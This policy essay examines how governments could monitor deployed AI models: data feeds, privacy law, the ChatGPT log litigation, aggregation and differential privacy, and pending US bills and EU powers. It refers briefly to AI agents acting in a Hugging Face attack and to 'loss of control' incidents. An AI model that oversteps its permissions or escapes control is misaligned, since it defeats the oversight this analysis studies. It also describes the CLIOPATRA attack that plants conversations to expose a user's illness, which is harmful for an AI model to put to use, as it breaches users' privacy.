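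A broker must verify its customers' identities before they trade, so an official who finds suspicious trades under a customer's code can get the customer's name. An AI developer may have only an email address, or nothing at all for people who use its model through another company's application. People also reveal far more about themselves when they talk to a chatbot than when they buy shares. Since the SEC couldn't sustain support for keeping investors' names in a central database, a government should expect stronger resistance to a database that linked names to conversations.

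Americans trade shares and options on nearly 30 exchanges, and shares also trade on about 40 private systems and through hundreds of brokers. Only a handful of developers make the most capable closed AI models, so getting them to agree on a format should be easier than getting FINRA's 3,200 member firms to adopt one. But exchanges and brokers need the SEC's permission to operate, and share trades rarely bypass all of them. AI developers need no such licence, and a feed from the largest developers would not cover anyone who ran an open-weight model instead.

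### What an AI regulator could copy

The swap repositories show why a regulator should settle the reporting format before collecting any data. An AI regulator would need to specify how to count a conversation, when a changed system prompt makes a new version, and what to enter when a filter's result is uncertain. It should also set a standard for timestamps. The SEC's 2026 proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official time, because records from different companies can't be used to reconstruct events if the order is unclear. AI incidents can have the same problem. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators had to match evidence from two companies to work out what the agents had done.

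Regulators also need to look for errors from the first day and tell companies what they find. British firms can request samples of the reports they have sent and must compare them with their own trading records. An AI regulator could also return samples to developers, which would catch honest mistakes such as Citadel's. It would need the test requests and inspections that can check a developer's records from outside to catch anything else.

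CAT's builders introduced it gradually. In 2020 the SEC let brokers start reporting in five phases, and FINRA kept its older audit trail until September 2021, when it decided the new data was accurate enough. An AI feed could also begin small, with model versions and usage totals from a few developers, while the authority kept relying on incident reports and its own tests. It could add flagged conversations later if the simpler records proved accurate and officials had a specific use for more data. That would avoid paying for functions that few people use, such as those CAT's managers are now removing.

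A government planning an AI feed should first decide how to fund it. CAT's designers split its cost among companies that disagreed about who should pay and had unequal control over the amount, which led to years of litigation. With public funding, the government would both design the system and pay for it, but a legislature could withdraw the money. CAT's reduced budget for 2026 is still more than fifteen times what the American AI centre receives in a year. Planners should also allow for AI agents multiplying the number of records, as trading software did in the options market.

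## What happens to users' privacy?

People tell chatbots about their health, debts, legal troubles and relationships. Stanford researchers studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that in more than half, people handed over tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), people were most likely to do this when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* (Lubbe and Epstein, 2025) describes therapy as one of the leading uses of AI and notes that chatbot transcripts lack the legal privilege of a therapist's notes. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan decided that chatbot conversations also lack the protection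 given to conversations with a lawyer.

### What a government could do with its own copy

Developers already hold users' conversations, but a company that objects to one can do little more than close the account, while a government can prosecute the user. Prosecutors in the Los Angeles Palisades Fire arson case alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*.

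Investigators in that case already had a suspect when they looked for his conversations, but a standing feed would let them search conversations to find suspects. American police have searched phone locations this way, using "geofence" warrants that make a company list every phone near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, warns of "reverse prompt warrants", which would demand the names of everyone who had typed a certain request. Google later moved its location records onto users' own phones, so that it could no longer answer geofence warrants. If a developer did the same with conversations, the government could still search the copy it already had.

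Governments also find new uses for records they already have. The articles of impeachment that a House committee approved against Richard Nixon in 1974 accused him of seeking confidential tax information for improper purposes. In April 2025 the US Treasury agreed to let immigration officers request people's addresses from tax records, which led to lawsuits. Someone who asks a chatbot about an expired visa would have similar reasons to worry. A government can also change what counts as a crime, so a conversation that was harmless when someone had it could become evidence later. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, writes on TeachPrivacy (2026) that prosecutors can get warrants for evidence of whatever the law forbids, and gives abortion and protest as examples.

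Hackers could steal the data even from a well-meaning government. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A database that combined users' conversations from several developers would be a more valuable target than any one developer's.

### Which instruments expose users

Probes avoid most privacy problems because they contain only the government's own questions. The main exception is a test built from real users' conversations. The privacy risks of live data feeds vary greatly.

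| Feed | What officials could learn about a person |
|---|---|
| Service status and model version | Nothing |
| Usage totals by sector and region | Usually nothing, but a total for a small town or a rare profession may describe only a few people |
| Counts from misuse filters | The same, with worse consequences for anyone in a small group |
| Records of agents' tool use | Websites opened, files read and people contacted, unless the developer removes these details |
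| Flagged conversations | Everything said in them |
| Full logs | Everything said to the model |

Even if developers sent the government only the conversations they flagged as suspicious, nearly all the people in them would be innocent, because dangerous conversations are so rare. Removing names wouldn't fully protect these people, since someone who describes their job, town and illness may still be identifiable.

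### American law on records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but for decades it gave little protection to information people had shared with a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected interest in the bank's records. According to the official summary, reproduced by Tax Notes, the customer had voluntarily given the information to the bank. In 1979, the Court applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

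In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to phone companies' records of customers' phone locations, because the records revealed so much about a person's life. The Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a bank robbery that police had solved with a geofence warrant. It held that getting even two hours of location history from Google was a search, although users had turned the feature on themselves. It compared these records to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

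Solove reads this ruling to mean that the third-party doctrine may not apply if the data form an exhaustive record of someone's life, the service is indispensable to daily life, or people see the data as their own. Chat histories fit the last description well. They are an exhaustive record only for heavy users, and judges could disagree about whether chatbots are indispensable yet.

Best Lawyers adds that *Chatrie* doesn't settle the matter, because a chat log isn't location data, and considers *United States v. Warshak* (2010) more useful. In that case, a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the content of emails. But Fallon notes that a few months before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally can't expect privacy in their Google searches. In 2026 the law firm Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* still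 described the Fourth Amendment's protection of chatbot conversations as an open question.

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 might protect users more clearly, because it generally requires a warrant for the content of stored electronic communications. Congress wrote it with email in mind, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* found no reported decision on whether it covers a conversation between one person and a chatbot. Pfefferkorn argues that it does. For more than 20 years courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications, even though a computer receives it. Federal agents cited the Act when they applied for ChatGPT records from OpenAI in 2025, though Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have copied the wording from a standard form.

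The Act also restricts what providers that serve the public may voluntarily give the government, with exceptions such as user consent and emergencies. If it covers AI developers, an AI institute couldn't get a routine feed of conversations just by signing an agreement with them.

### When the government demands reports in bulk

The closest American precedent for a compulsory feed comes from banking. According to Law.co, a 1970 law let the Treasury make banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report domestic cash transactions above $10,000. Banks, customers and a civil liberties group sued. According to FindLaw, they argued that a bank ordered to keep records acts as the government's agent and so seizes its customers' papers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the rules, but it didn't decide whether the domestic reports violated customers'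 rights, because none of the customers who sued said they had made a cash transaction that large. Two justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise serious constitutional questions, since a person's finances can reveal their beliefs and associations. A feed of users' conversations would reveal far more about them than reports of large cash transactions.

Companies have their own rights against government searches. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer who asked, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4 because hotels couldn't get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as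 mining and gun dealing, but nobody has established that AI is one of them.

New York City later ordered home-rental platforms to send it details of every host and listing each month. The city wanted the data to find illegal rentals, but the order covered lawful hosts too. In January 2019 a federal judge blocked the order, finding that Airbnb and a competitor were likely to win their claim that it was an unreasonable search. The ruling was preliminary and came from one trial judge, but the case is closer to AI telemetry than *Patel* was because it involved a regular bulk feed from online companies.

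Courts sometimes relax the warrant requirement for searches with a purpose other than law enforcement, and a regulator might argue that it qualifies because it wants to study AI and isn't looking for criminals. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and passed the results to police. An AI institute that sent suspicious conversations to prosecutors would risk the same ruling. Usage totals that identify nobody are much less of a problem, and the main legal question about them is whether the company had a fair chance to object.

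### Britain and the European Union

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Britain's version of it, an authority needs a legal basis to collect personal data, even if a company already holds the data. It must collect no more than it needs and generally use the data only for its stated purpose. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, religion, politics and sex life, all of which appear in chat logs. National security work is partly exempt.

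These rules don't cover anonymous data, so the definition of "anonymous" matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) applies the three tests in the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines. To pass, the data must not let anyone single out a person, link the data to information about that person elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. Britain's regulator asks whether a "motivated intruder", a competent person using public sources, could identify someone. Sector totals can pass such tests, but chat logs often fail even with the names removed.

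According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. This requirement doesn't create a live feed to the government.

In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that EU law forbids governments from making phone and internet companies send intelligence agencies indiscriminate bulk records of who communicated with whom, when and where, even for national security. The campaign group Privacy International had brought the case over Britain's use of such transfers. In a companion ruling, the court let governments order companies to keep these records for everyone for a limited period, if the country faces a serious threat to national security and a court or independent body can review the order. It set similar limits on orders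 to companies that host online services.

Those cases concerned records about communications. In 2015 the court had said that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A compulsory feed of full chat logs would therefore be very hard to defend in the EU, but counts that don't identify anyone would probably be acceptable.

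Since leaving the EU, Britain no longer has to follow new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice, but it remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may intercept communications in bulk if it has strong safeguards at every stage, and that Britain's earlier system had lacked some of them. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve a bulk interception warrant. The Act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing", so it is easier to treat a chatbot as one side of a conversation under British law than under American law. But only the intelligence services can use these warrants, which must mainly target communications with people overseas. AISI would therefore need developers' agreement or a new law.

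### The fight over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Stored conversations can be sought as evidence in lawsuits that have nothing to do with the users who wrote them. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, accusing it of copying their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the Times also demanded 1.4 billion conversations that month, and that OpenAI later restored users' control over deletion.

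By July 2025 the publishers had reduced their request to 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers objected, and in November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. OpenAI protested in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of the logs had nothing to do with the claims.

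District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the court: the number of logs was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, personal details were removed, and an existing order restricted how the parties could use evidence. The judge also reasoned that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court refused to let the government use a similar argument about location history. The rulings are compatible because one concerned evidence in a private lawsuit and the other a police search, but they show how much less protection users may have when someone other than the state requests their data.

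In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, O'Brien and Noveck report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), the New York Times alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those requested, and redacted the rest until they were "unusable".

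If that last complaint is right, OpenAI removed so much to protect users that the logs lost their value as evidence. A government that asked for anonymised conversations would have the same argument with developers, who could cite privacy to justify deleting anything that embarrassed them.

### Summarising conversations in groups

A government can learn a good deal without receiving any conversations. The simplest protection is to publish totals only for groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, applies this idea to text. *Clio* (2024) and later descriptions of the system give four main steps:

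1. A model reads each conversation and writes down a few features, such as the user's request, leaving out identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features, and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A second model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

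An analyst sees a description such as "people asking for help with job applications" and the size of the group, but no conversations.

These steps usually work, but nobody can calculate how well, because they depend on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of the system with invented medical conversations. They knew only a target's age, gender and one symptom, but by adding their own conversations they got the system to reveal the target's illness in up to 65 percent of cases. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

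Anthropic considers it possible for an outsider to exploit a study by planting conversations, but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The outsider wouldn't know when the study was taking its sample or what question it was meant to answer, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in the random sample and get past human review. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of three studies, and the team failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider an attacker who had learned a study's design and planted conversations to exploit it.

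Continuous monitoring would weaken Anthropic's side of this argument. If a government asked the same questions every week, an attacker would know the questions and the timing. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed users over time.

Publishing statistics repeatedly also undermines minimum group sizes. Suppose a region's total of users who asked about bankruptcy is 212 one day and 213 the next. Both groups are large, but someone who knows that only one new person joined the service that day can infer that this person asked about bankruptcy. Anthropic gives a similar example within a single release. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, a reader can work out that the last one showed high frustration, even though a group of one was too small to publish.

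### Adding noise to the count

Differential privacy deals with this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to each published figure. It limits how much any one person's presence can change the chance of any result:

P(result with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person).

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, whatever else an attacker knows.

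Take a daily count to which each user adds at most one, such as the number of people whose requests set off a fraud filter. The developer can meet the guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is

√2 / ε = 1.41 / 0.1 ≈ 14.

If the true count is 900, the published figure will be within 30 of it on 95 percent of days, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But the noise will overwhelm a true count of 3, and the published figure will be negative 37 percent of the time. The method therefore hides the small numbers that a government looking for a rare weapons plot would want to see. A better formula would not fix this, because any output that reliably revealed one plotter would break the privacy promise made to everyone else.

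Each new release also uses up some of the protection. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the rule known as basic composition, under which the ε values of successive releases add up. For someone who counts every day for a year, the total is

365 × 0.1 = 36.5.

The guarantee then allows a result to be e^36.5, or about seven quadrillion, times as likely with that person as without them, which is no meaningful limit. A more careful calculation reduces the total from 36.5 to about 13.9 if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in a million, but that still allows a factor of about a million. These are worst-case limits, so they don't mean that anyone could learn that much about the person. The most frequent users lose the most protection, since a person who appears in the count on only three days has a total of 0.3.

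The office could instead fix the total ε for the year and divide it among the releases. The table is based on a total ε of 1, with each user adding at most one to each count.

| How often the office publishes | ε per release | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of a count of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.0027 | 516 | 57% |
| Weekly | 0.019 | 74 | 8% |
| Monthly | 0.083 | 17 | 2% |
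| Once a year | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2% |

Daily figures would be useful for a count of a million but not for a count of 900, so an office could publish large national totals daily and smaller ones monthly. It would also have to limit the number of categories, because a user who appears in ten on the same day uses up ten times as much privacy protection as a user who appears in one.

Liu and colleagues applied differential privacy to a simplified version of Clio. Their system, Urania, adds noise when it groups conversations and when it picks keywords for each group, and the model that writes the summaries receives only those keywords. At the weakest privacy setting, Urania captured 72 percent of the topics that the ordinary method found. At the strongest, it captured 8 percent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Another model, used to compare the summaries, often chose the private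 ones, but it gave both kinds very low scores on average.

Urania also protects individual conversations rather than users, so someone who discusses the same illness in 40 conversations gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests. A government feed would need to protect whole users and handle conversations that keep arriving, both of which Liu and colleagues describe as open problems.

### Analysing conversations where they are stored

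A government could also send its questions to the developer instead of bringing the data to its own computers. Anthropic tried this with outside researchers in 2026. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote questions for a model to answer about each conversation and tested them on the public WildChat collection. After its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the questions, Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, checked the results by hand and sent the researchers only group descriptions and totals.

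The arrangement protected users and still produced findings that Anthropic hadn't planned, but it was slow, used a lot of staff time, and left out business customers. Anthropic removed or edited less than 5 percent of the results in each study, mainly descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. Those are among the results a security agency would most want, and it might not let a developer remove them.

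Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a result. If a question required the model to name a problem in every conversation, it named one, however trivial. Anthropic also warns that its group descriptions tend to give the worst interpretation of what users are doing. An official who didn't know this could take the results of a badly worded question as evidence of widespread crime.

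Privacy and verification pull in opposite directions here. The less officials can see, the more they depend on the developer to run the analysis honestly. Secure hardware can reduce this dependence. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system that Google uses for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech on phones. It works in five steps:

1. The phone of a user who has agreed to share data encrypts a transcript and specifies which programs may process it.
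2. A key service runs inside a sealed part of a processor that Google says its own staff can't enter.
3. The service releases the key only to programs that match published code.
4. Inside the sealed area, a small AI model assigns the transcript to a topic.
5. Software adds up the topics, applies differential privacy with ε = 1 for each user, and releases only the noisy totals.

Outsiders can inspect the code and check that it is the code in use. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the technical design. Google admits that the privacy guarantee is subject to "known weaknesses" in current chips.

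A government and a developer could agree on a program of this kind that neither could then change secretly. But the phone app encrypts its data before Google receives it, while a chatbot's developer normally receives readable conversations. The hardware could prove that the right program had run, but not that the developer had given it all the conversations, so officials would still need test requests and inspections.

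These methods are private because none of them identifies a particular attacker, so an official who sees a worrying total would need another way to investigate. Access could come in two stages, as with the customer codes in the Consolidated Audit Trail. Officials would routinely see anonymous totals but would need a warrant to read any conversation.

### Do people hold back when they think the government is watching?

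The best evidence of how surveillance affects what people read comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by American intelligence. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) examined 32 months of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent that June, depending on the measure, and the longer trend turned from growth to decline. Reading these articles was legal, so the people who stopped had probably done nothing wrong.

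Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the same revelations. They had people rate each term by how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the American government. Searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others. Outside the United States, searches on sensitive personal matters also fell.

Both studies compare one period with another, so changes in the news could explain part of the falls. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran an experiment in which 255 people read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes, and some first saw a reminder that the government monitors the internet. Among people who thought most others disagreed with them, the reminder made some less willing to give their opinion, mainly those who considered surveillance justified. However, the experiment measured only what participants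 said they would do.

Nobody has measured how AI telemetry would affect users' behavior. The reaction might be weaker than in 2013 if a government announced openly that it collected only totals. But a user who hears that "the government monitors ChatGPT" may be deterred without looking into safeguards such as minimum group sizes. The harm could also be greater than with searches, because people go to chatbots for advice on addiction, abuse or suicidal thoughts. If they stopped, officials would see fewer such conversations and might conclude that the problems had become less common.

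### Developers already scan conversations

Supporters of monitoring can reply that users have already lost this privacy. Developers store most conversations for weeks, run filters over them and have staff read some of the flagged ones. OpenAI has said since 2025 that it may refer imminent threats of serious violence to the police. Supporters can argue that if a company can do this to protect its business, a government should be able to do it to protect the public.

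The reply is largely right about counts. If a developer already knows how many requests its filters blocked yesterday, reporting that number doesn't expose anyone further, provided the groups are large. The reply is much weaker for conversations. Users haven't clearly accepted what companies do now. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without consent. Someone who dislikes one developer's practices can switch to another or run an open-weight model, but a national feed would cover every large service they might switch to.

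An AI company can also limit the government's access to users' conversations. OpenAI's policy is to give American police the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or something equivalent, and it can challenge a demand that is too broad. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI still receives very few demands for a company of its size. A continuous feed would give the government the conversations before anyone could object.

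Scanning also has a different legal status when the government orders it. Federal law requires American technology companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but expressly doesn't require them to look for it. A company that chooses to search its own service is not bound by the Fourth Amendment. If the government ordered the search, a court could treat the company as the government's agent, and defendants could ask judges to exclude the evidence, which could make it harder to convict the few dangerous people the scanning caught.

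## Who should do the monitoring, and with what legal powers?

Whoever runs the test questions, receives the data feeds and checks both needs legal authority over companies that may not want to cooperate. A government could have an agency use its own instruments, place evaluators inside developers, license private auditors with continuing access, or leave the monitoring to developers and make them report what they find. Congress is considering several of these arrangements but has enacted none. The European Union already has powers over developers that the American and British institutes lack.

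### Four arrangements compared

| Who monitors | Access | Skill | Independence from the company | Independence from politicians | Exposure of users' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with its own instruments | Public endpoints, and more if a law compels it | Has to compete with developers for staff | High | Low, unless a law protects it | None from probes, a lot from a feed of conversations |
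| Government evaluators inside developers | Internal systems and unreleased models | The same problem, though staff learn on the job | High at first, but may fade | Low | They can read records on site without copying them |
| Licensed private auditors | Whatever the law and the licence require | Can pay market salaries | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Moderate, since officials grant the licences | Another company sees the records |
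| Developers with a duty to report | Everything | Highest | None | High | Few new copies |

Part of the case for a government agency is that it would have few companies to monitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers. It suggests that with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private assessment industry, which doesn't exist yet.

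Evaluators inside a company see more than outsiders do, but they can still miss problems. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan. They did not stop the London Whale's trades, partly because the bank had left the trades out of its routine reports. Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a proposal to use independent auditors for this role instead of officials.

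Private auditors are a popular choice. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But verifiers may be lenient to win developers' business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. The concern about vendors is sound, though the claim overlooks the tests by the British and American institutes. The federation wants a separate body to accredit evaluators and help fund them.

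Financial auditors have had a public supervisor since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron scandal. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed. The board chooses many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, a licence and a professional reputation don't guarantee careful work, and investors know about these failures because a public body rechecks the auditors' files.

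Banking also shows what can go wrong when companies have to monitor themselves. American banks must watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to crimes including conspiracy to commit money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years while limiting its spending on compliance. An AI developer would have the same reason to limit spending on monitoring, and officials without their own monitoring tools might take as long to notice.

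### What the federal bills would allow after release

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Sponsors | Who examines the models | What a model needs before release |
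|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | To meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The regulator's approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard |

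The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, so officials would see systems that have no public endpoint. Once a model was in use, the government would rely more on incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

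Another clause would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Evaluators would have to keep measuring capabilities to enforce the limit on their growth. Most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force, but the emergency power would start almost at once.

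Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for each advanced model. The idea predates the current alarm about AI, and OpenAI once openly supported it, according to CSIS. A licence gives a regulator continuing influence if the regulator can add conditions or withdraw the licence when the model changes. If the licence covers only the version a company submitted, it will go out of date as quickly as a pre-release test.

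The FRONTIER Act would do the least to set standards, but it is the most specific about monitoring after release. The details here come from the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan's support. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

The July text would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation for "ongoing assessment", including of models they used only internally. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The organisation would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. It would have to report at least every six months, describe any limits on its access, and send each report to the government and the company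 at the same time. By contrast, when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove most non-public information before publication.

The developer would still choose the verifier. To discourage leniency, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A verifier would therefore risk its whole business by being too generous to one client.

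The July text also requires incident reports within 72 hours, and its list of incidents includes "loss of control" of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although it fell outside California's law. But the 72 hours start only once the developer knows of the incident, as with California's deadline. The new regulator would have no general power to demand documents or question employees about a report.

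Another weakness is that the text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

All three bills would let states keep stronger laws, which is a recent change. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the FRONTIER Act's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The July bill limited the override to state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in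 September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

Developers are trying to shape the legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

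### The White House accord

While Congress debates, the White House has an agreement with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The agreement, signed in September 2026, contained four commitments but no dates. The White House's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates.

By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team monitoring the safety of its models and to have hired an outside auditor for the same purpose. It is also to announce a plan for technical controls by that date. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that these controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent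 committee of their boards review compliance by the same date.

The AI labs' promises to hire auditors are voluntary, and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The deadlines also don't specify how much an auditor may see, who will receive its findings or what happens if they are bad. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so the six companies could end up with standards that can't be compared.

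Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six, although both host other developers' models. An auditor at Anthropic couldn't read customers' conversations on Amazon's Bedrock, because Anthropic can't read them either. The accord may still help if the auditors gain experience that a later law can draw on. Americans for Responsible Innovation called such voluntary commitments a step forward, but warned that they reach only as far as companies allow.

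### What the EU can demand and Britain can't

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

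The Commission can demand documents and then evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, 200 times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

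These investigative powers don't amount to continuous monitoring, because the Commission must state its reasons and set a deadline each time it requests access, and the Act doesn't provide an ongoing data feed. The Commission could still run routine probes through ordinary accounts and use its formal power only when the results look suspicious. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

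It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet, since the Act does not oblige it to announce a request for access. In January 2026 it used another law, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

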